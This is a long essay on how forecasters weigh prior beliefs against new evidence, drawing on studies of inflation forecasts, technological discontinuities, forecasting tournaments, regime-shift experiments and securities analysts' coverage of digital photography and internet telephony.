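The financial crisis is a better test of whether people give up a model, because many economists had to reconsider how the economy worked. Giacomini and colleagues studied inflation forecasts from about 75 forecasters on Bloomberg's terminals. They fitted a model in which each forecaster starts with a personal forecast up to 18 months before the end of the year and updates it by Bayes' rule as monthly price data arrive. They use "faith" to mean the precision of the starting forecast, or 1 divided by its variance.

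Giacomini and colleagues' 2018 working paper estimates faith at about 322 in normal years and 8.5 in 2008–09. Forecasters behaved as if the typical error in their starting forecast was 0.06 percentage points in normal years and 0.34 in the crisis. The estimates for single years are less reliable. The paper highlights a fall to 0.0001 in 2008, but the standard error is nearly 17, so faith that year could have been close to zero or about as high as in 2009, when the estimate was about 17. In the other six years, the estimates ranged from 110 to 366.

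During the crisis, 40% to 50% of forecasters changed their forecasts in a typical month, about the same as in other years. Bloomberg emails forecasters a monthly reminder, and most revisions come soon after it, so their timing may depend more on the reminder than on the news. Sheng and Wallen did find less rigidity during the same crisis, but they counted only revisions above a certain size. A plausible explanation is that forecasters revised about as often as before but by larger amounts.

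Forecasters who trust their starting forecast less don't necessarily give more weight to news, because the signal may have become noisier too. Between normal years and the crisis, the variance of the starting forecast rose by a factor of about 38, and the variance of the monthly shocks that make the signal unreliable rose by a factor of about 44. With these estimates, the model's formula gives the first monthly signal a weight of about 15% in normal years and 13% in the crisis. The model therefore doesn't imply that forecasters relied more on new data in the crisis, even though they became far less certain. Both weights are rough, because the estimated variance of the shocks in the crisis is very imprecise.

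The stronger evidence that forecasters changed their models is that this model stopped fitting. In the crisis years, disagreement rose until about 11 months before the end of the target year, whereas in other years it fell steadily. The consensus also became much more accurate around the middle of the forecasting period. Giacomini and colleagues conclude that forecasters replaced their old models partway through. Replacing Bayes' rule with Patton and Timmermann's weights improved the fit in the crisis, and the weight on new data peaked in the middle of the period. However, those weights depend on how close each signal came to actual inflation, which forecasters could not yet know. A high weight may therefore reflect how informative the data were rather than how much forecasters chose to trust them.

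*Agreeing to disagree* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, repeats this interpretation. The abstract of the article that Giacomini and colleagues published that year is more cautious. It no longer mentions a loss of faith and states only that differing priors and inattention don't explain the disagreement during the crisis. That claim is easier to defend, because ruling out one explanation does not establish which of the others is correct. For example, forecasters may have kept their models but disagreed about how to apply them to unfamiliar data.

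The study also covers only one crisis, which affected two of its eight target years. Inflation fell unusually fast in that crisis, partly because oil prices collapsed, so forecasters might behave differently when inflation rises or when they are forecasting growth. Attention alone is unlikely to explain what happened in 2008, because the forecasters had access to the same monthly price data and could see one another's forecasts, yet their forecasts moved further apart for part of the crisis.

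## The case that disagreement comes from reading the same news differently

After a surprising inflation figure, one economist may see a brief jump in energy prices, while another may see the start of a lasting rise in inflation. Their forecasts can move apart even if they started with the same belief and give the figure the same weight. Wider disagreement after a shock therefore does not by itself show that forecasters have fallen back on their prior beliefs.

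A forecaster's reading of a signal is the forecast they would make from that signal alone. Suppose that everyone gives the prior the same weight w, and that people with high priors are no more likely than others to have high readings. The variance of forecasts across people is then

disagreement = w² × variance of priors + (1 − w)² × variance of readings

| What differs between forecasters | What changes | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
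|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (variance 1) | w rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Readings (variance 1) | w falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Priors (variance 1) and readings (variance 4) | w falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.60 |
| Priors (variance 1) and readings (variance 4) | w rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Priors (variance 1) and readings (variance rises from 1 to 4) | w stays at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

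If forecasters differ only in their priors, relying more on those priors raises disagreement from 0.25 to 0.64. Relying less on priors produces exactly the same rise if forecasters differ only in how they read the news. Disagreement can also more than double with no change in how much forecasters rely on priors. Someone who knows only that forecasts have spread out therefore can't tell whether forecasters are relying on priors more, less, or as much as before. Patton and Timmermann's conclusion that economists rely more on priors in recessions depends on their model, in which economists' readings of the news hardly differ.

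Kozeniauskas and colleagues argue that w falls. In their model, volatility leads firms to rely less on the shared past and more on private signals, such as their own sales or competitors' prices. The basic model reproduces about half of the fluctuations in common measures of uncertainty and disagreement, and more than two-thirds once it includes a small risk of economic disaster, so the mechanism is large enough to matter. But the model assumes that everyone has the same prior, so it can't be used to test this mechanism against differing priors.

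Noisier private signals can increase or reduce disagreement. If the shared prior has an error variance of 1, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 1 increases disagreement from 0.16 to 0.25, because the signals differ more. Raising the noise variance to 4 reduces disagreement to 0.16, because people give their signals little weight.

### News that drives forecasts apart

The firms in that model disagree because they have different information. Kandel and Pearson (1995) made the stronger claim that people disagree about the meaning of news they have all seen. Manzan (2010), in *Differential Interpretation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, explains their test. If two forecasters read a release the same way and give it the same weight, the gap between them should shrink and the more optimistic one should stay more optimistic. Kandel and Pearson looked for pairs who broke this pattern,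 where the optimist revised up while the pessimist revised down, or the pessimist ended up more optimistic than the optimist. They found many such pairs among analysts who forecast company earnings.

Overtaking is the weaker evidence of the two, because when both forecasters revise upwards, the pessimist can pass the optimist just by giving the news more weight.

Kandel and Pearson also pointed to days when investors trade heavily although the share price barely moves. This suggests that some investors read an announcement as good news and others as bad. If everyone read it as good, the price would rise and few people would want to sell. Bamber, Barron and Stober's *Differential interpretations and trading volume* found support for this argument in how analysts revised their annual earnings forecasts after quarterly results.

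*Differential Interpretation Of Information In Inflation Forecasts* (Kandel and Zilberfarb, 1999) uses a survey of Israeli business executives that spans 1985, when the country's inflation regime changed abruptly and executives had to form new beliefs about inflation. The results reject the hypothesis that the executives all interpreted information identically.

However, forecasters who retreat to their long-run averages can produce the same diverging revisions. Suppose two economists have long-run averages of 2% and 4%, and both think the latest data point to 3%. With a w of 0.2, they forecast 2.8% and 3.2%. If they then trust the data less and raise w to 0.6, they forecast 2.4% and 3.6%. One has revised down and the other up, although they read the data identically throughout. The test works only if forecasters start from their last forecast, and the evidence from downturns suggests some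 may go back to an older belief instead.

### Optimists read news optimistically

Manzan estimated how individual members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters respond to the latest release of the variable they are forecasting:

revision = (1 − w) × (release − previous forecast − bias)

A positive bias means the forecaster thinks the release overstates what is to come. Across six economic variables, the typical forecaster has a bias near zero, but individual biases vary, most widely three quarters ahead. At that horizon, forecasters typically give the release a weight of 30% to 70%. By the target quarter, the weight is typically 70% to 90%.

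Optimistic forecasters also tend to think that releases understate the future, while pessimists tend to think they overstate it. This link makes disagreement larger than the formula implies. If priors and readings each have a variance of 1 and w is 0.5, disagreement is 0.5 when they are unrelated and 0.75 when their correlation is 0.5. The link appears in both the draft and the published version, Manzan (2011). But pessimists give news less weight in the draft, while optimists do in the published version, so the result about weights looks fragile.

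A larger problem is that the bias Manzan measures may actually reflect a long-run prior. An economist who believes growth always returns to 3% will expect growth three quarters ahead to be higher than a release of 1% suggests. In Manzan's regression, this would look like an optimistic reading of the news. Such priors would also make optimists appear to read news optimistically, and these differences would shrink as the target date approaches. Manzan found both patterns. In *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?*, Manzan (2021) acknowledges that it is hard to separate priors from interpretation without assuming a particular model.

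Studies with different assumptions have reached different answers. Lahiri and Sheng (2008) attributed disagreement mostly to priors at long horizons and to differing interpretation at short ones. Patton and Timmermann, who used the same survey data, found only a minor role for interpretation. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2015), in *Models, Inattention and Expectation Updates*, could explain inflation forecasts in normal years by assuming that everyone who updates gives public data the same weight. Removing differences between forecasters' models made the fit for disagreement 156% worse, while removing inattention made it 37% worse. They suggest that inattention may explain why other researchers found differing weights, since a forecaster who missed a release looks like one who gave it no weight. But their definition of a "model" includes any fixed personal bias, so a forecaster who always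 reads price data pessimistically would count as having a different model.

Forecasters' disagreement during the European inflation surge of 2021–22 is harder to explain by prior beliefs. In *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters*, Conrad and Lahiri (2024) report on the German research institute ZEW's survey of forecasters at banks and insurance companies. Disagreement about a year's inflation normally shrinks as the year goes on. For both 2021 and 2022, it grew and peaked in November, when it was higher than is usual in the survey even at the longest forecast horizons.

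If forecasters differed only in their priors, their disagreement couldn't exceed the spread of those priors, because w, the weight on the prior, can't be more than 1. Long-range forecasts give a rough measure of that spread, so a heavier weight on unchanged priors can't explain disagreement above the usual long-range level. Either forecasters read the news differently or their priors had moved further apart. Old forecasts may also have contributed, since most of the year's price data are available by November and anyone who had stopped updating would have been far from the rest.

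### Why more evidence may not settle the matter

Differences in interpretation can keep people disagreeing even as evidence accumulates. In standard theory, two people who see the same long series of signals eventually agree if they know what the signals mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this conclusion can fail if they are even slightly unsure what the signals mean.

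Suppose two economists each start out 50% sure that trend growth has changed, and then 60% of a very long series of indicators are positive. One thinks this share is twice as likely if the trend has changed than if it hasn't, while the other thinks it is half as likely. By Bayes' rule, they end up 67% and 33% sure. More indicators won't bring them closer together, because both already know the share exactly and disagree only about what it implies.

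Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate such doubts with a search for secret nuclear weapons. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a weapons programme, but residue at every site would suggest a faulty detector or unusual local geology. Past some point, people trust the evidence less as more of the same kind arrives.

Their main result is that, for any standard model, some tiny amount of doubt about the signals makes both people nearly certain that they will end up disagreeing. Whether a given kind of doubt does this depends on how much probability people give to signal frequencies far from the ones they expect. In the paper's main example, agreement breaks down if that probability falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Beliefs can also converge for a long time before they separate,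 so growing agreement may not last.

People in the model come to agree on how often each signal will appear, and disagree only about the underlying state. The result is therefore less applicable to forecasts of next year's inflation. Economists will see the answer, so under the theory they have little reason to disagree about it forever. The result applies better to questions that no single release settles, such as whether trend growth has changed or whether a benchmark score reflects general ability in an AI system.

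### Agreement about the type of shock

Forecasters might also disagree about what kind of shock has occurred. A fall in demand usually lowers both output and inflation, while a fall in supply lowers output and raises inflation. Two economists who see the same drop in output could therefore make opposite inflation forecasts.

Morley, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Disagreement over the Nature of Macroeconomic Shocks*, inferred what kind of shock each forecaster saw from revisions in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1981 and 2021. They classed forecasters who revised growth and inflation in the same direction as seeing a demand shock, and those who revised them in opposite directions as seeing a supply shock. They put anyone who left either forecast unchanged in a third group. The method uses only the direction of revisions, which forecasters judge better than the size. In tests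 on 54 regular participants, 63% revised inflation forecasts in a rational direction, but only 28% passed a stricter test that also covers size.

Outside recessions, two random forecasters were in different groups about 56% of the time. In recessions this dropped to about 38%, even though numerical forecasts usually spread out. Disagreement over demand and supply therefore can't explain why forecasts diverge in downturns. The method may account for part of the drop, because revisions in calm quarters are often tiny and their direction may be little more than chance. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that recessions leave forecasters more divided about the type of shock.

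Morley and colleagues suggest that uncertain forecasters give noisy news less weight and fall back on their differing priors, which supports Patton and Timmermann's view. But they did not estimate those weights, and they note that people who agree on the type of shock can still interpret the news differently. For example, two economists may agree that demand has collapsed, but one may expect this to cut growth by one percentage point and the other by four.

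Brenna and Budrys (2024), in *The term structure of judgement*, find that most disagreement comes from forecasters reading the same news differently. They fitted a statistical model of the economy to each forecaster's predictions and treated whatever the model could not produce from past data as judgement about future shocks. Differences between the fitted models accounted for roughly a third of disagreement, and judgement accounted for the rest. Forecasters generally agreed on which shock mattered most but not on its size. This result depends on the assumption that all forecasters use the same general type of model, and judgement about future shocks may itself draw on long-held beliefs.

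### Are priors just older information?

Robin Hanson questions the distinction between priors and information in a short post on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that Patton and Timmermann's results suggest differences in late-breaking news explain little of the disagreement. But forecasters may also differ in what they know about the big picture, which can lead them to prefer different models of the economy. An economist who has studied the inflation of the 1970s closely might expect a price shock to last longer than a colleague who has mostly worked with data from the calm decades that followed. Their survey answers would look like the result of different priors, even though each had reasoned soundly from different evidence.

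If Hanson is right, disagreement should narrow when people share what they know. The growth survey is evidence against this, since its optimistic and pessimistic economists had eighteen years to read each other's arguments and did not converge. But knowledge gained over a career is hard to pass on in a published report. Conrad and Lahiri attribute long-run disagreement partly to forecasters' different historical backgrounds, which is compatible with Hanson's view. The objection doesn't affect the formula, but it changes what a high w means, because a forecaster who weights the prior heavily may be relying on relevant evidence that others lack.

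### Data that would separate the explanations

The Bloomberg survey records when each forecaster revises, which lets researchers rule out some explanations for disagreement. Giacomini and colleagues found that even forecasters who updated at the same time disagreed, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. If researchers also collected long-run forecasts from the same people before a shock, they would be able to tell whether those who later diverged were returning to the long-run averages they already expected.

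Probability forecasts offer a more direct measure of w, the weight on the prior. Under Bayes' rule, w equals the variance of a forecaster's new distribution divided by the variance of the old one, so if the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, w is 0.5. In the 2021 paper, Manzan applied this to American and euro-area surveys and found that forecasters often became less certain after a large surprise, whether good or bad. The implied w is then above 1, which is impossible for a weight, so the measure tends to fail when it would be most useful. Some of these cases arise because surveys ask for probabilities in fixed ranges, so a narrow forecast can appear to widen when it moves across a boundary. In others, forecasters may have seen an event they had thought very unlikely and replaced their prior altogether.

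A survey could avoid this problem by asking forecasters in advance how they would respond to different results. Suppose two economists both forecast inflation of 2%. The first would move to 2.5% if the next release were 3%, and to 3% if it were 4%. The second would move to 3% and 3.5% in the same cases. Each raises the forecast by half a point for every extra point in the release, so both have a w of 0.5. But the second responds to each release as the first would to one a point higher, so all of their disagreement comes from how they read the news.

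## The case that holding to base rates is usually right

One view is that forecasters should stay close to the base rate unless the evidence for a break is very strong, because surprising data are far more common than lasting breaks.

Suppose 14 of every 1,000 new data points in a series reflect a real jump. A forecaster has a test that flags 90% of real jumps but also 10% of ordinary points. Out of 1,000 points, it will flag about 13 real jumps and 99 ordinary points, so a flagged point has only an 11% chance of being a real jump. Even after a fairly good test flags a point, the forecaster should still expect the old trend to continue.

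The two error rates are invented, but the figure of 14 in 1,000 comes from a survey of the history of technology.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for precedents to help judge how likely a sudden jump in AI is in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about 90 suggestions from readers, friends and web searches. It gathered data on 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the strength of chess programs.

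For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress minus five, or a 95-year jump. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to count as a definite departure from it.

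| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Jumps of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Clear departures from the trend | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one clear departure | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 clear jumps of more than a century's worth of progress. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb, which put energy per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and 1.4% of its new data points were jumps of this size.

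More than three-quarters of the 88 apparent jumps were not clear departures from past trends, usually because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic. This only partly supports the view that most apparent breaks are noise, since poor data can also hide a real jump.

AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 12 trends in 38, or 32%, is probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and classes 12 of them, or 24%, as having had a big jump. Its rough guess is that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%. The post's figures are quick judgments, based mostly on Wikipedia entries.

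The survey may also have missed jumps. AI Impacts had not fully examined about 50 of the suggested cases, and some of its data cover short periods. It found no jump from AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but it had only two earlier years of results for comparison. The choice of measure matters too. Penicillin produced no jump in American deaths from syphilis, although it was much easier on patients than earlier treatments. A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that almost any development looks smooth in hindsight if researchers examine enough measures. The commenter thinks it is more useful to ask whether the people who had to respond were caught off guard, which can't be determined from AI Impacts' figures.

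Some jumps in one trend could have been predicted from another. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. A forecaster could have predicted the jump by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by relying on the history of Atlantic crossings.

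Grace's findings also count against expecting progress to return to its old pace after a jump. The growth rate changed sharply at the time of a jump in 14 of the 20 trends that had one, compared with a sharp change at any point in one of the 18 trends without a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it may come from the method, because a change of pace between two widely spaced data points will look like a jump.

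In an earlier analysis, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large jump in a technology quite low. After the survey, Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than they had seemed, though still not very common.

### Why accurate forecasters move in small steps

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence about how skilled people revise their forecasts. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 volunteers who answered geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The typical question stayed open for about three months. On average, volunteers made two forecasts per question and changed their probability estimates by 20 percentage points per revision. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points per revision.

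Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on squared error and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that gave the wrong outcome a 100% chance. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Volunteers who made frequent, small changes to their forecasts averaged 0.29, and those who made infrequent, large ones averaged 0.43. People who made frequent, large changes or infrequent, small ones scored in between.

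Volunteers who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Those who frequently updated their forecasts were no more accurate than other people at the start but improved as the questions went on.

About half the volunteers had taken an hour of training, which included how to find comparable past cases and calculate a base rate. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%, and trained volunteers made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that base rates may have kept people from giving too much weight to the latest news. But the training also covered how to combine sources, so base rates may not explain the whole effect.

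This does not mean that forecasters should deliberately shrink their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, final accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved accuracy slightly, by 0.3%, and 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger revisions. Small revisions work for people who start close to the right answer, but someone who starts far from it will stay wrong for longer by moving cautiously.

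Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are much more common, although the tournament did cover upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis.

### Individuals overreact while the consensus underreacts

Professional economists tend to revise their forecasts too far. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression of forecast errors on revisions for individual forecasters as well as for the consensus. For most economic and financial variables, individuals overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted. They explain the overreaction with a theory called diagnostic expectations, in which people overestimate the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely.

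Both results can hold because individual errors largely cancel in the average. Suppose many economists forecast growth of 2% when growth will be 4%. Each then receives a private signal that differs from 4% by chance. Because the signals are noisy, each economist should give theirs a weight of 0.4, but they all use 0.6. An economist whose signal is 6% raises their forecast to 4.4%, when the best forecast from that signal is 3.6%. But the signals average 4%, so the consensus rises only to 3.2%, while anyone who could see all the signals would forecast almost 4%. Over many such episodes, the regression would give a coefficient of −0.33 for individuals, a sign of overreaction, and 0.67 for the consensus, a sign of underreaction.

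Holding more firmly to a prior is therefore good advice for someone with a single noisy source, but worse advice for someone who sees a whole panel revise in the same direction, because averaging has already removed much of the noise and the consensus probably hasn't moved far enough. This depends on the panelists making independent errors. If they all relied on the same misleading headline, their average will be misleading too.

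The tournament volunteers seem to be an exception, since most of them would have gained from larger revisions. But Atanasov and colleagues also compared how much forecasts moved over time with how much a Bayesian's should. By that measure, forecasts moved too much on average, and only those of people who made small changes moved about the right amount. Both findings may have arisen because volunteers responded too weakly to useful news and also made revisions that reflected no useful news.

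### When people react too much or too little

Companies have both overreacted and underreacted to signs of change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe how Xerox moved substantial resources into X-ray chip manufacturing in the late 1980s, expecting an industry-wide shift that never came. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. It lost its dominance of the American market and eventually went bankrupt.

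Massey and Wu ran three experiments to find out when each mistake is more likely. Participants watched a computer draw balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. The chance of a switch ranged from about 2% to 20% per draw. Each urn's main colour made up 60% of its balls in the noisiest setting and 90% in the clearest. Participants knew these numbers, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer at every step.

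In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each draw. When switches were most common and signals clearest, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by only 12. When switches were rarest and signals noisiest, it should have raised them by 6 points but raised them by only 2. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. Massey and Wu had predicted the largest shortfall with common switches and clear signals. The shortfall was largest there in percentage points, but it was proportionally larger with rare switches and noisy signals, so these averages alone only weakly support their theory.

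The second experiment is a better test. Massey and Wu chose sequences of draws so that the correct probability of a switch was about 40%, 50% or 60%, and used all three levels in every setting. The 32 participants generally overestimated the probability when switches were rare and signals were noisy, and underestimated it when switches were common and signals were clear. Since the correct answers were nearly the same across settings, random error in how people used the scale can't explain the difference.

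In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. The best strategy was to predict blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. With the rarest switches and noisiest signals, people first predicted blue when the chance of a switch averaged only 11%. With the most common switches and clearest signals, they waited until it averaged 90%.

Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People respond mainly to the signals they see and pay too little attention to how often the source changes and how reliable its signals are. A later experiment with 30 participants, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, also found that system neglect describes people's errors well.

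Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people usually know which way a signal should move them but not how far, so people respond too similarly to weak and strong signals. For example, someone who starts at 50% should move to 55% after a report from a source that is right 55% of the time, or to 90% if the source is right 90% of the time. They might instead move to 60% in the first case and 80% in the second.

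These findings limit the case for holding to base rates. Reminding people of the base rate should help when breaks are rare and signals are weak, because people tend to overreact in those conditions. But when breaks are common or the evidence is strong, people already adjust their forecasts too little, and the reminder could make those forecasts worse.

Forecasters outside the laboratory have a harder task, because nobody tells them how often their field changes or how reliable a new kind of evidence is. But the experiments suggest that knowing the odds is not enough, because Massey and Wu's participants had them on the screen throughout and still gave them too little weight. Practice helped only a little.

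### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

The best prior for what AI systems can do may be a poor one for how they affect society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. If they are right, a forecaster can abandon an old trend in benchmark scores and still rely on how slowly institutions have changed in the past.

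Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A forecaster who expects new treatments to arrive as fast as AI improves ignores the slowest step. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they noted that the use of AI in some safety-critical fields has lagged decades behind its invention.

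The argument is weaker where a capability can have effects without waiting for a slow institution. The Clay institute's two-year wait will delay any prize for the Riemann proof, for example, but mathematicians can build on the proof at once. Institutions can also change abruptly. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there, and ask whether computer simulation could make drug testing faster. If regulators accepted simulations in place of some trials, the length of past trials would become a poor guide to how long future drug testing will take.

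Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If the gap lasts, a jump on a benchmark with checkable answers will be a noisy signal about open-ended work, and forecasters should discount it. But the gap could close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

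Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its outlook. It gives plausible reasons to expect slow effects, but it doesn't test whether AI is spreading at the pace of earlier technologies.

### When relying on a prior is an error

A forecaster who keeps to the base rate and misses a real break hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In the jump-test example, someone who gives each flagged data point an 11% chance of being a real jump will find that about one in nine are real, as the forecast implies.

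Staying at 11% as evidence accumulates would be an error. If a second, independent test also shows a jump, the chance that the jump is real rises to about 53%, and a third such test raises it to about 91%. The chance rises this much only if the tests can fail for different reasons. Three benchmarks whose answers all leaked into a model's training data would provide little more evidence than one.

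Forecasters can also misapply a base rate. At AI Impacts' average rate, someone who follows one trend might never see a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous pace, but someone who follows 100 unrelated trends should expect one about every ten years. Once a jump has clearly happened, the rarity of such jumps no longer matters much. The useful base rate is then how often progress returned to its old pace after similar jumps. Grace's counts suggest that it often did not.

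A base rate also becomes less useful when the process behind it changes. For example, the record of solved Millennium Prize problems became less relevant as AI began to produce new mathematics.

Such a change may begin without a large jump. By 1986, physicists had an accepted theory that seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 degrees above absolute zero. That year researchers found a superconductor near the limit. Its temperature was not far above the existing trend, but it was a ceramic, which was unexpected. Within a year, a related material had passed 90 degrees. There was little warning in the temperature record, but the new kind of material gave forecasters a reason to trust the old trend less. Even this clue is unreliable. Grace estimates that the twentieth century saw about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, and most of them don't appear among the causes of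 the survey's large jumps.

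## What analysts and experts did when a technology changed

Findings about recessions may not carry over to changes in technology. Economic growth usually recovers after a recession, so an economist who falls back on the long-run average may be wrong for a year and then right again. But sales of photographic film never returned to their old level after digital cameras replaced film.

The evidence also differs from that on economic forecasts, because economists have forecast the same variables every month or quarter for decades, while most technologies are replaced only once. For some technologies, the best record of what experts believed is what they wrote at the time. These writings can show whether the experts noticed the change, but not how much they relied on prior beliefs in their forecasts.

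### Securities analysts and digital photography

Securities analysts write reports on listed companies and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. Mary Benner, a management researcher, studied how they treated digital photography, which threatened established film companies, and internet telephony, which threatened established phone companies. Her paper *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2008) found that analysts' reports largely left out the new technologies. For several years the technologies had little apparent effect on recommendations or share prices. Analysts and investors kept rewarding the companies for cash from the old business, even as it became more certain that the old technology would become obsolete.

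In *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010), Benner examined which of the companies' own responses analysts noticed and favoured. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology*, 2010), Benner read and coded 814 reports (8,166 pages) on Kodak and Polaroid, written by analysts at five investment firms from 1990 to 2001, the year Polaroid declared bankruptcy.

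Both companies sold digital cameras as well as hybrid products that combined film with digital technology. Between 1990 and 1996, analysts mentioned Kodak's hybrid Photo CD 38 times and its hybrid APS camera system 144 times. They never mentioned the DCS 100, a new Kodak digital camera. The press published 493 stories about Kodak's new digital products in the same years, so analysts could easily have heard of them. The comparison is a little unfair because the press count covers several products, while the analysts' count of zero is for the DCS 100 alone.

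The analysts sometimes wrote about digital cameras, and were consistently critical of them. When they upgraded Kodak's shares to "buy", they cited the performance of film. They didn't begin to acknowledge that digital photography was important until the last year of the study. Their criticism suggests that they had considered the new products and discounted them. When they didn't mention digital cameras, they may have either doubted them or not been paying attention to them.

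For telephony, Benner coded 420 reports by Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank on four large American phone companies. The reports run from 2002, when the internet phone company Vonage launched, to 2005. The analysts ignored the companies' own internet-based products, such as Verizon's VoiceWing, despite hundreds of press articles about them. But they referred nearly 800 times to the companies' applications to offer long-distance service under a 1996 law.

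These counts measure attention, not belief. An analyst might have expected internet calls to take over by 2010 and still seen no reason to discuss them in a report on next year's profits.

### A new measure of success

Investors expect growth companies to increase their revenue and income companies to produce steady profits and dividends. When internet telephony arrived, American cable companies were generally growth stocks and phone companies income stocks. Both then began to sell the same bundle of telephone, internet and television.

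*Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* (Benner and Ranganathan, 2013) used this overlap to test whether analysts judged similar strategies alike, following nine companies from 2001 to 2008. Analysts were consistently more positive about the cable companies, even after Benner and Ranganathan controlled for financial performance and capabilities. The difference came from analysts being more favorable to companies whose shareholders preferred growth. It shrank as growth investors bought phone company shares and became less common among cable shareholders. Analysts therefore judged the new product partly by a category that investors had settled on before the product existed.

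Benner and Ranganathan's *Measuring up* (2017), also published in *Organization Science*, describes how that category changed. It draws on analysts' reports and transcripts of phone companies' earnings calls. At first, analysts pressed the companies to reverse strategies that hurt income. The companies' results then worsened on the traditional measures, and managers began to describe their plans in terms of growth. Analysts eventually favoured the strategies they had opposed and thought less of some they had supported. They even judged a company by its growth when it was not pursuing growth.

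The analysts revised only after the old measure had started to look bad. A count of words in the reports and calls shows the same shift towards growth, but some of that shift may be analysts picking up the managers' language without changing their forecasts.

### Paid to forecast the next few quarters

One possible defense of the analysts is that they weren't paid to predict the end of film. Most work for brokerages that earn trading revenue from large investors. Those investors also rank analysts every year, and Benner and Ranganathan note that analysts' pay and careers depend on the rankings. The investors have good reason to care about the near term. Huang and You (2026) explain that someone with private information about next quarter's earnings can profit from it quickly and at fairly low risk. A bet on earnings two years ahead is exposed to many unpredictable shocks.

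Kodak's history supports this reply. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that Kodak's film sales began to fall only in 2001. Worldwide digital camera sales did not reach a million a year until 1999, and by then so many companies had entered the market that falling prices made lasting profits hard for anyone. Kodak had the largest share of the digital camera market in the mid-2000s and still filed for bankruptcy in 2012. An analyst who ignored Kodak's digital cameras in 1995 was probably right that they would add little to profits over the next five years, and perhaps ever.

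But digital photography was going to destroy the film business whether or not Kodak made money from digital cameras. A share's value also depends on profits many years ahead. INFORMS quotes Benner's finding that analysts' optimism about film-based products was generally not followed by success.

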